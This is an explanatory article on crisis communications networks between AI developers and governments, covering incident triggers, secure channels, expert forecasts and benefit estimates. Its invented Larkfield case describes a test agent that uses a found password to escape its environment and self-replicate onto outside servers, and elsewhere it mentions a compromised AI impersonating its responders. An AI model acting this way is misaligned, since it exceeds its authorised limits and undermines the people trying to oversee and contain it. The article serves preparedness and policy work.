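# Crisis communications networks between AI developers and governments: design, expert rankings and prospects of adoption

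## What a crisis communications network for AI incidents is

A crisis communications network for AI incidents is a set of named contacts, secure channels and agreed procedures that AI developers and governments set up in advance so that they can exchange urgent messages when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. The developers are mainly frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government contact is an AI safety or security institute, a national cybersecurity centre, or the ministry that handles emergencies. So far the network is mostly a proposal. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that governments have playbooks for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and coordination channels for nuclear threats, but almost nothing comparable for AI.

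### Events that call for a fast line

Researchers tend to define AI incidents broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines them as events in which AI systems cause or nearly cause harm to people, property, the environment, rights, infrastructure or the public interest. A chatbot giving someone bad medical advice fits that definition but does not warrant an urgent call to a minister. The network is for a much smaller set of events, in which a delay of hours matters and whoever first notices the problem cannot deal with it alone.

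One such event is the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model elsewhere, where the developer can't monitor its use or cut off a user. Another is an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code on its own, going outside the scope its operators authorised. The extreme version is loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers.

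The AI industry currently worries most about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a republished Axios report, executives at leading AI companies expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that shuts down access to financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major event within six to twelve months. These predictions are hunches from unnamed people, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat its own crisis scenarios as inevitable.

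Outsiders are least likely to detect an event when a developer finds, in its own tests, that an unreleased model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon. At that point nobody has been harmed and only the developer knows. If the developer has no one to call, the government finds out when the developer chooses to publish the finding or when someone leaks it.

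### The parts

The simplest part is the point of contact, a named person or desk at each member that answers at any hour and can reach decision-makers. Even this is easy to get wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns in its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information fails to reach those who need it when no one has a clear duty to receive it or act on it.

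The channel between these desks has to be authenticated, so that each side knows who is calling, and it has to keep working during the emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, lists deepfake impersonations of national leaders among the possible malicious uses of AI, and a developer's head of security is presumably no harder to imitate. If the executives who expect an attack on internet connectivity are right, a network that ran on ordinary email and chat would fail when its members needed it.

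Triggers are the conditions that require or allow a member to send an alert. Researchers have studied them in more detail than any other part of the network. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a flowchart of eight criteria that sorts an incident into one of three outcomes: escalate (it needs international coordination), alert (other countries should know or may need help) or discard. Most of the criteria concern harm and its spread. Under one criterion, however, an incident is escalated at once, even if no one has yet been harmed, if a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights have left the developer's hands, or if the developer has lost control of it. This follows the World Health Organization's rule that a single case of smallpox must always be reported. The reasoning is that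 the time to intervene is short, the likely damage is severe and hard to reverse, and no single actor can see both the cause and the harm. Gomez and colleagues criticise the triggers in California's AI law SB 53 and the EU AI Act because they mostly apply only after harm has occurred.

They then ran ten incidents through the flowchart, which classed five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The flowchart worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign. But the discards included an alleged ricin plot that the researchers class as a near miss, and a case in which someone had failed to pass on a credible warning. The test was small and the researchers were assessing their own design, but it suggests that even a good list of triggers will miss some incidents. It also shows that the network can't be used for every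 kind of harm. Psychological harm from chatbots, spread thinly across a very large number of users, doesn't begin at a particular moment, so a trigger for it would either never fire or fire constantly.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) instead defines incidents by the developer's own safety claims. A developer would write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deploying it, and any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. This could catch events that no list anticipated, but only if the developer had made a relevant claim. It would not help before the document existed, so it could miss capabilities discovered midway through testing. With either a list or a national security case, someone has to judge whether an event qualifies, and Mengesha and colleagues note that disputes over whether a threshold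 has been crossed can block joint action altogether. This is a reason to let members call on suspicion alone, while still requiring them to call when an obligatory trigger is met.

Message formats get less attention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines that implicitly require a finished root-cause analysis will lead to premature and unreliable reports. A first alert should therefore include only what the sender has observed, how sure it is that an AI system was the cause, what it has done so far, and what it wants the recipient to do. Gomez and colleagues similarly allow for uncertainty by attaching a confidence level to the finding that AI played a causal role.

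Developers' willingness to use a crisis network depends on its confidentiality rules. A developer that tells a government agency about a stolen model gives it evidence of the developer's own failure, and perhaps trade secrets. The Forum believes that sharing quickly loses value once participants fear regulatory penalties, lost competitive ground or legal liability. Its members' agreement therefore allows recipients to use shared information only for certain safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection or fixing weaknesses in their own systems. A government may not be able to accept the same terms, because an agency that learns of a crime or other breach of the law may have a duty to act on it, and the public has some claim to know. A workable rule would probably protect the content of an early alert for a time without granting immunity for what caused it.

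A crisis network also needs government participants with the authority to act. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance, for any given scenario, who would detect the event, which agency would own it, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop it, such as access to cloud providers or the right to order a shutdown. The paper's pilot exercise rated government capabilities against a library of crisis scenarios and found that coordination (mobilising institutions, acting jointly with other countries) was useful under nearly every strategy a government might adopt. When only capabilities that would stop the crisis outright were counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and the power to contain a deployed model in 32%. The researchers rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and treat the ranking as tentative.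 Still, it is plausible that coordination helps in nearly every crisis but is rarely enough to stop one, so a network is much less useful if its government desk cannot order anything or quickly reach someone who can. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect under pre-defined conditions, including rapid data requests and temporary limits on a system's operation, with judicial limits and transparency to prevent abuse.

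Drills help keep the rest of the network working, because phone numbers change, staff leave, and unrehearsed procedures tend to fail under pressure. Somani and colleagues ask developers to write escalation protocols and train on them regularly, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that its teams already work through crisis scenarios. However, an internal exercise does not test the link to outside contacts unless a government desk takes part.

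### Who talks to whom

The link between developers and governments is the core of the network because, as Chatham House notes, private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they don't know about. Governments have intelligence about hostile actors and legal powers over third parties that no company has. The link has to run both ways, because an agency that finds a stolen model on a foreign server, or sees a wave of attacks that looks automated, needs to reach the developer as fast as a developer needs to reach the government.

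Developers also need to reach each other, because an attacker who has found a way around one company's safeguards may try it on the next. In a recent South Korean case reported by Ya Libnan, a hacker allegedly used tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. Neither developer could have seen the whole crime from its own logs. The closest existing link between developers is a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it, exchanging information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under legal terms designed to satisfy antitrust law. The Forum reports that the first year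 brought concrete safety improvements but does not specify them. No Chinese developer takes part, so the agreement would not have helped the developers in the Korean case combine their information.

The link between governments has two purposes. The first is to warn countries that an incident is about to reach them. The Future Society argues that governments need dedicated channels for passing warnings abroad, as well as the ability to detect and respond to incidents at home. The second is to keep rivals from misreading each other, for example when one state sees an AI-driven attack coming from another's territory and cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. For this purpose, Chatham House favours quiet back-channels between decision-makers because it considers multilateral forums too slow for an emergency, though such forums can agree on shared language beforehand.

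Some of the evidence for a gap between governments is weaker than it looks. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* blames missing diplomatic channels for the patchy response when people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Indonesia banned the service, Britain's regulator Ofcom demanded answers and California's attorney general invoked state law, each within its own borders. But the affair was public, so these authorities already knew about it, and a phone line would not have given them the jurisdiction they lacked beyond those borders.

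### Arrangements that look similar

A crisis communications network supports incident response, the real-time work of containing the damage. People in this field use several related terms loosely, but the Frontier Model Forum separates incident response from information sharing and incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous and runs in all directions, while incident reporting follows a defined event and usually runs one way, from company to authority.

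The national database that The Future Society has called for is an example of incident reporting. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) compares it to the systems that already track aviation incidents and medical device failures. Companies would file entries and officials would learn from the accumulated record, but nobody would need to respond immediately. Reporting is harder to distinguish from crisis communication when the deadline is short. The 2025 proposal based on national security cases would have developers notify an agency within 24 hours so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment. The report would start a conversation between them, which would take place over the crisis network. As the Forum cautions, requiring companies to report incidents does not create the capacity to respond to them.

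Routine sharing of threat information is less urgent than the traffic on a crisis network. When one developer tells others about a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, the recipients can test their own models over the following days. The network is also easily confused with public crisis messaging, because in public relations "crisis communications" means managing what customers, journalists and voters hear. *Leadership Crisis Prevention Strategies* (Marshall, 2026) describes crisis teams drafting a statement when news coverage is already starting. By contrast, the public may not see the network's messages until much later.

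A crisis communications network for AI incidents most closely resembles a hotline, such as the one between Moscow and Washington, which is meant to keep the two governments from going to war by accident. An AI network would have many members, including competing private companies, so it would need rules about who receives what information, which two parties barely need.

### Where the proposal came from

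Advocates most readily cite that Cold War line, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, as a precedent, and Wilkinson and colleagues want "red phones" for AI. Cybersecurity is arguably the better model. Many countries have computer incident response teams, standing groups of specialists who help identify attacks and coordinate the response. Chatham House credits contacts between such experts with bypassing ordinary diplomacy during the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak. These teams also deal daily with private firms, whereas the Moscow–Washington line connected only governments.

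The literature specific to AI is recent. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to sudden national-security threats from AI. In September 2024, an international group of experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, called on governments to set up institutions for the same purpose, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The papers of 2026 moved towards communication mechanisms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends trusted channels between agencies and developers, along with crisis communication protocols.

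Their aims differ. Wilkinson and colleagues think that serious global rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis, and they want channels in place partly so that good rules can follow. Most of the others want only to limit the damage. In a separate paper on developers' safety policies, Mengesha suggests that so little coordination exists because those policies concentrate on prevention, since everyone would benefit from coordination but only those who build it would pay.

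Researchers have also asked forecasters whether such a network would reduce harm and whether anyone will set one up. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* describes superforecasters as people with top accuracy records in past forecasting tournaments, of the kind that the psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that governments and developers will adopt the network by some date, while a conditional forecast gives the chance of something else, such as a catastrophe, if they do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that a conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. For example, if countries adopt the network only after a terrible incident, worlds with the network may look more dangerous than worlds without it, even if the network helps.

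## How a network would handle an incident, and why that might reduce harm

An invented case shows how a crisis communications network would work. Larkfield, a frontier developer, is testing an unreleased model as a coding agent over a weekend. The agent finds a working password in its test files, leaves the test environment, writes a program and installs it on ten servers that belong to other companies. The program copies itself to other machines, and the number of compromised systems doubles every 12 hours. Two of the first ten servers belong to a telephone company in a country that has poor relations with Larkfield's home country.

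### The invented incident, step by step

Detection depends on Larkfield's monitoring software, which flags strange traffic at 02:00 on Saturday, and on the engineer on call, who must decide whether the flag is just a logging fault. This step can fail if the flag sits unread until Monday, or if the telephone company notices the intrusion first and has no reason to suspect an AI system. Gomez and colleagues point out that a threshold is useless if it depends on data that nobody holds. A warning scale could help the engineer judge how serious the incident is. The one in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes a Level 2 for isolated incidents in deployed systems and a Level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control that corrective measures do not fix. Much of the scale is based on counting incidents in products already in use, so it suits a slow build-up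 better than Larkfield's case, in which an unreleased model causes serious trouble overnight.

The engineer then wakes Larkfield's duty officer, who has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. If only the chief executive can authorise that call, Larkfield may lose hours while its lawyers discuss liability. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds that developers have clear internal triggers and named decision bodies, but that their policies focus on internal responses and treat each hazard separately. For example, a model that copies itself to computers outside the company but fails to improve itself fits none of the existing triggers well. Companies already face lawsuits over such decisions. According to CIVICUS's *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company’s policies* (2026), 38 lawsuits accuse OpenAI of failing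 to warn police about a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

At 03:30 the duty officer sends the first alert to the night desk of her country's AI security institute. She reports that an agent has left its test environment and that she knows of ten affected servers. She adds that she is fairly sure the agent caused this, that Larkfield has switched it off, and that she needs help reaching the servers' owners. The main danger at this step is that she delays the alert until she understands the cause. The law might not require her to report this early, either, if its reporting triggers apply only after harm has occurred, as most of SB 53's do.

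The desk officer doesn't yet know whether the caller is from Larkfield. He hangs up, rings back on a number that the two organisations exchanged months earlier, and asks for a code that Larkfield does not keep on its ordinary network, where the agent might have read it. He has to decide how much checking to do before he wakes anyone senior. If the contact list is out of date, a genuine alert stalls at this step. A successful check proves only who is calling, so the desk officer still has to find out whether the duty officer's account is right.

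That is the purpose of the shared assessment, a call between Larkfield's engineers, the institute's specialists and the cloud companies that host the affected servers. Larkfield's engineers supply most of the facts, and the government's lead agency decides how serious the event is. The call can go wrong if nobody on the government side can follow the technical account, or if participants use the same words to mean different things. Mengesha cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for nuclear events as a remedy, because it lets different organisations understand a report quickly without arguing over definitions.

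Containment involves several decision-makers. Larkfield can shut down its model and cancel the stolen password on its own authority. Chatham House recommends that developers build in "kill switches" for this, along with circuit breakers that divert a model's output when it meets dangerous conditions. Neither would stop the program already running on other people's machines. The cloud companies have to isolate those servers, and an owner may object, say because one of them handles a hospital's appointments. The government can then ask for the servers to be isolated, or order it if it has the power. Hasty isolation may wipe the logs that investigators need.

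Meanwhile Larkfield sends other developers the program's file signatures and a description of the weakness the agent used, so that they can check their own test environments. Doubts about competition law could delay this warning, and too much detail could show criminals how to do the same thing. The lead agency, probably with the foreign ministry, decides whether to warn the unfriendly government. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, proposes limiting such a channel to factual technical information about shared risks such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. Participants would not use it to assign blame, and governments would deal with openly hostile acts elsewhere.

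Finally, the lead agency decides with Larkfield when to end the emergency. They risk standing down while a dormant copy survives on a machine nobody has checked. Gomez and colleagues separate four layers of recovery: containing the incident, restoring control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring society to its earlier state. The network could plausibly close its emergency calls after the first two and leave the rest to ordinary channels. A review follows, and Chatham House would prefer an international body, such as the network of AI safety institutes, to audit what worked. Larkfield's lawyers will want its engineers to say as little as possible in that review, especially if victims are preparing to sue.

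### Earlier containment

The most direct argument for the network is that responders who learn of an incident sooner can stop the damage sooner. The Future Society makes this argument in *What Governments Need to Stop AI Incidents From Becoming Crises* (2026), which focuses on "moderate" incidents that grow into severe ones. It proposes channels between countries that would carry both warnings and lessons about preventing crises. On this view, the network is useful well before a catastrophe, while the problem is small enough for ordinary measures to work.

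In the Larkfield case, the number of compromised systems after *t* hours is

10 × 2^(*t*/12).

Suppose containment takes 24 hours once the right people know. If they know at once, the spread stops after 24 hours at 40 systems, but if the alert takes two days to reach them, it stops after 72 hours at 640. If Larkfield used all of the 24 hours that *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* allows, the spread would reach 160 systems, four times as many as if it had called immediately.

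The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the program doubled every hour, it would in theory reach about 168 million machines in a day. A telephone call would be too slow, and only automatic cut-offs could help. If it doubled every ten days, a day's delay would add less than one system, and an ordinary email would be fast enough. A crisis network is therefore most valuable for incidents that spread over hours or days. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of vulnerable machines, so the formula overstates the effect of long delays.

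A government also needs more than an early warning to act early. When Mengesha and colleagues rate a government capability against a crisis scenario, they look for the earliest moment at which three conditions hold: the scenario has created a need for the capability, a well-meaning government with the capability would know and agree that it should use it, and the capability can reach its target. An alert from Larkfield mainly helps with the second condition, and gives the government no new power over a server in another country.

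### Fewer misattributions between states

The telephone company in the unfriendly country sees an intrusion from abroad with a tool no one has seen before, and the country's government may conclude that a foreign intelligence service did it. If that government retaliates before it learns about the faulty test, the two states will be in a confrontation that neither intended. Karson and Koh think existing lines between Washington and Beijing are poorly suited to preventing this, because the people at either end lack the expertise to assess an AI incident and have no shared definitions or procedures for one. They also acknowledge that calls on earlier lines have gone unanswered because of political quarrels.

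A government that had launched the attack deliberately would also call it an accident, so a suspicious recipient should give little weight to a bare assurance. Technical details are more useful because the recipient can test them. If the warning includes the program's signature and a way to remove it, the telephone company's engineers can find out within hours whether the removal works, even if their government distrusts the sender. The recipient then has some evidence besides the sender's word, which is a good reason for Karson and Koh's restriction to technical facts. This doesn't fully solve the problem, since a guilty state could sacrifice one tool to make its story believable.

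It is also easier for governments to agree on what happened if they have not yet taken public positions. Chatham House notes that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 fed political division and conspiracy theories, which undermined efforts to respond better next time. It recommends joint investigation and attribution, at least among allies. For rivals, it seems more realistic to aim for each side to hear the other's technical account before deciding how to respond.

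### Pooled technical knowledge

No one in the Larkfield case has all the relevant information. Larkfield knows how its agent behaves, the cloud companies know which machines are communicating with each other, and an intelligence agency may know whether a hostile group has started using the program. On a shared call, they could reach a correct diagnosis faster than if each worked alone.

Pooling can also reveal an incident that no member would have reported. If four developers each saw one agent misuse a password in the same month, each might treat it as a minor bug. In their escalation framework, Gomez and colleagues therefore group incidents that share a root cause and judge their severity together. They take the idea partly from the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, which make firms combine computer incidents that have the same cause. For AI, someone would have to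 receive all four reports and notice the similarity, so members would also have to share events that fall below the threshold for an emergency call.

Chatham House goes further and proposes rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied countries, based in the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes already run joint tests and have agreements with developers. In an emergency, the teams would diagnose the threat as well as advise on it. This would help Larkfield's home country and its allies more than the unfriendly government, which is unlikely to give foreign specialists access to its telephone system.

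### Roles agreed before the pressure begins

Mengesha's paper on the coordination gap makes the fullest theoretical case for settling roles early. When a developer's internal trigger fires, other organisations do not know what the developer will do next, and they may be discussing that question for the first time during the crisis. Mengesha proposes "note-exchange", in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies share their plans beforehand, including how they would reason from a signal to an action.

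The proposed mechanism is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios, and each organisation would file standardised, dated plans setting out what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. Reviewers would then compare the plans. For a scenario like Larkfield's, they might find that the developer expected the cloud company to tell the servers' owners, while the cloud company expected the government to do it. A meeting beforehand would be enough to settle who should tell them, but discovering the gap on Saturday morning could delay the response by a day.

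To make organisations take the exercise seriously, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. Organisations might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own declared trigger was met. The bonds could backfire, because the easiest way for an organisation to protect its bond is to declare a trigger so vague that nobody can prove it was met. Mengesha lists deliberately vague plans among the failures that any such scheme must withstand. A smaller version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

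Part of the evidence for this proposal comes from laboratory games about climate change, in which players can avoid a catastrophe if they jointly contribute enough. When players don't know where the catastrophic threshold lies, contributions collapse, even among people who would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha infers that AI developers will hold back as long as they are unsure what danger level matters and how others will respond. The analogy is suggestive, but it is loose because the experiments varied what players knew about the threshold, while developers would mainly learn about each other's plans through the registry. A developer that learned its rivals planned to do very little might do less itself.

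Precedents for assigning roles are more encouraging outside AI. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* describes how the humanitarian system names a lead agency for each sector, such as shelter, health or telecommunications, and has standard procedures and capacity in place before a disaster. Mengesha points to a similar American practice, in which each infrastructure sector has a lead federal agency that brings operators together. But shelter and health are stable categories, whereas an AI incident may start as a cyberattack and end as a biosafety problem, so a government would also need a rule for handing over the lead.

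### A rough estimate of the yearly benefit

These mechanisms can be combined in a simple formula. The yearly benefit of a network is

chance of an incident × share of incidents in which a warning changes the outcome × share of the harm avoided in those incidents − cost of false alarms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance each year of a severe incident, a warning changes the outcome in 30% of such incidents, and in those it prevents 40% of the harm. The expected benefit each year is then 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.006, or 0.6% of the harm one severe incident would cause without a warning. If that harm were $100 billion, the benefit would be $600 million a year. Twenty false alarms a year, each costing $5 million in halted services and staff time, would reduce it to $500 million.

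Because the inputs are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the gross benefit by the same proportion. If a warning changed the outcome in only 3% of incidents, the gross benefit would be $60 million, and the same twenty false alarms would leave the network with a net loss of $40 million. That percentage is probably the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on everything that has to happen after the alert arrives. The chance of an incident is also uncertain. RAND, the research organisation, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, in which case 5% could be far too low, though many of those incidents would presumably cause losses much smaller than $100 billion.

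### Is communication the bottleneck?

Faster warnings achieve little if governments can't act on them. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this objection some support. In some of its loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were all indispensable, so a government missing any one of those 12 might fail altogether. All but one of the 13 generally had to be prepared in advance.

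The researchers compared the capabilities that scenarios called for with those that a competent government could improvise. The shortfall was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for AI-assisted biological attacks and 36% for AI-assisted cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do some of the work. If the pattern in these tentative ratings holds, a network alone would help most in the cyber and biological cases and least in the loss-of-control cases that many of its advocates worry about most.

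Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless want governments to fix coordination first. Naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with developers and allies already work would cost little, and governments can do both now. In his separate paper, Mengesha adds that starting early with an imperfect arrangement is better than waiting for a perfect one, because institutions need time to learn. Karson and Koh make a similar argument about a US–China channel. They concede that poor visibility of domestic incidents could cause confusion when the channel is used, but think waiting for domestic reporting to mature would take too long.

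These replies work if the network is a first step, but they are weaker if a government treats it as a substitute for legal powers and technical staff. Larkfield's alert gives the government a few extra hours, which help only if it has people who can act in that time.

### Complacency

A network might also make its members less careful, because they expect it to rescue them. The formula above shows how much extra risk would cancel the network's benefit. With the invented inputs, and assuming that each incident without a network causes a full loss, the network cuts the average harm per incident by 12% (0.3 × 0.4). If developers relaxed and the yearly chance of an incident rose from 5% to about 5.7%, the whole benefit would disappear, even with no false alarms. An increase that small would probably be impossible to detect in the data.

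I would expect a developer to have strong reasons of its own to avoid a disaster, network or no network.

Complacency is more likely to show up as false confidence in the plan itself. Mengesha warns that organisations may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or file detailed plans that they cannot or do not intend to carry out. Governments have made similar mistakes. As Mengesha and colleagues recount, pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. Twelve of the fifteen American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities also emphasised it.

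The usual remedy is to vary the scenarios and test the plans. Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios that cover different combinations of features, such as intended and unintended harm, so that any bias is at least visible. A drill in which the duty officer is on holiday and the main contact number doesn't work would also do more to reduce false confidence than filing more plans. Developers would still have an incentive to spend less on prevention, so regulators would have to keep their safety requirements as strict as they would be without a network.

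### False alarms

Suppose members send 200 alerts a year and two of them are real emergencies. A desk officer who treats each alert as probably false will be right 99% of the time, and will respond slowly to the two real emergencies. Mengesha notes that false alarms also damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed incidents let harm build up unseen. The Frontier Model Forum similarly worries that broad definitions in mandatory reporting could produce so many reports that officials overlook the serious ones.

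Raising the threshold would cut false alarms, but it would also discourage the early, uncertain calls that make the network valuable. Grading the messages would work better. Larkfield could send a low-grade notice at 02:30, asking the desk only to stand by, and upgrade it an hour later when the engineer confirms the ten servers. For harms that never stop, such as fraud, Gomez and colleagues borrow a method from finance, where banks expect some losses and escalate when those losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, an alert would likewise go out only when the rate of harm rose abnormally.

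Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working. These add traffic, but each desk learns what a normal message from the other looks like, which should make a real emergency easier to recognise. Keeping routine exchanges visibly separate from the emergency grade would limit how much attention they take up.

### Attacks on the channel

A network that can persuade cloud companies to shut down servers is an attractive target. An attacker could impersonate Larkfield and report a fictitious outbreak at a competitor's data centre, flood the desks with calls during a real attack, or listen in to learn what the defenders know. A list of unresolved weaknesses in frontier models would be valuable to any intelligence service. The compromised AI system might also have access to the developer's email, calendar and staff directory, which would help it imitate the people trying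 to contain it.

Separate equipment, call-backs and codes make impersonation harder and take little time. If the number of compromised systems doubles every 12 hours, it grows by about 1% during ten minutes of checks. For drastic measures, the network could require a second person at the developer to confirm over a different line. Until then, the cloud companies could take only easily reversible steps, such as cutting a server's outside connections without erasing it.

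Members should limit what they share in case someone is eavesdropping. Mengesha recommends tiered access and delayed release for sensitive technical information. In the Larkfield case, the telephone company needs the program's signature and removal instructions on Saturday morning, but it does not need a full account of how the agent escaped. Larkfield can give that account to a smaller group once other developers have fixed the same weakness.

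## How experts and superforecasters ranked the policy and judged its adoption

The estimate of a network's yearly benefit in the Larkfield case used invented inputs because too few AI emergencies have occurred to supply real ones. Researchers can fill part of that gap by surveying forecasters on how likely a severe incident is, how much a network would reduce the harm, and whether governments and developers will set one up. Experts and superforecasters reportedly favour a crisis communications network for AI, but the page with this ranking could not be opened, so no scores or adoption forecasts from it appear here. Forecasters have published estimates of the danger a network would address, how well some similar policies would work, and how soon governments will intervene in AI releases.

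Most of these come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among the institute's lines of work and gives nuclear risk as an example. FRI's AI surveys of mid-2026 dealt mostly with other matters. The one that ran from 16 June to 7 July, summarised in FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about AI's benefits and did not rank policies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) does ask about policy responses, but to changes in the economy.

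### The panel behind most of the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's main survey on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to track how their views change. At launch, the experts included 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with AI scientists and people from industry. The panel also had 60 superforecasters from geopolitical tournaments and 1,400 members of the public. Many in the public group had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged. The Institute weights their answers to match the US population, but weighting can't correct for that engagement.

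The Institute calls each round of questions a wave. Panelists give numbers and write down their reasons, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of those reasons. They also divided the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between different people's average forecasts.

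Each part accounted for roughly half of the total. If the Institute asked when governments will set up a crisis network, one expert might answer 2032, give or take three years, and another 2045, give or take ten. A median of many such answers would show neither how uncertain each expert was nor how much they disagreed. A ranking alone would show even less, because it leaves out how far apart the policies were.

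### How likely a major incident is

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered the risks of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035 and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031.

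These answers give a rough check on the 5% yearly chance assumed earlier. For the median expert, the chance is about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5), or roughly 3% or 4% a year. Multiplying medians is an approximation, since the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. The result is close to 5%, but the earlier estimate assumed a loss of $100 billion each time, and the Institute's definition includes an accident that kills 50 people and costs far less. If the average loss were $10 billion and the yearly chance 4%, a network that avoided 12% of the harm would save about $48 million a year, less than the $100 million the earlier estimate allowed for false alarms.

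How much a network could help also depends on the kind of event. Panelists most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. They expected transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often. A cyberattack that spreads over several days leaves time for phone calls, but a crash caused by driving software would be over before anyone could call. A quick warning might still help get other vehicles with the same fault off the road.

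The Institute also asked about much larger disasters, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It described a slow future, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of such a disaster in the slow future at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and in the rapid future at 5% and 10%. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This is the closest the Wave 9 panelists came to making a case for a fast communications line, but they were considering years of adaptation, while a crisis network saves hours.

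People who specialise in AI risk have given gloomier answers. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) is a press release about a study of 272 experts in 37 countries, run by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants usually answer, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. On current trends, the experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to end in catastrophe, meaning over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. With "pragmatic mitigations", reasonable measures that are worth their cost, that number fell to five.

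A crisis network is a cheap and reasonable measure, but that drop is not clear evidence for one, because the experts judged the mitigations as a bundle and their answers can't show how much any single policy contributed. The study also shows how much the choice of respondents may matter. Specialists in AI risk may know more about it than LEAP's economists do, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. A policy ranking from either group would probably reflect that difference.

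### What a high rank would mean

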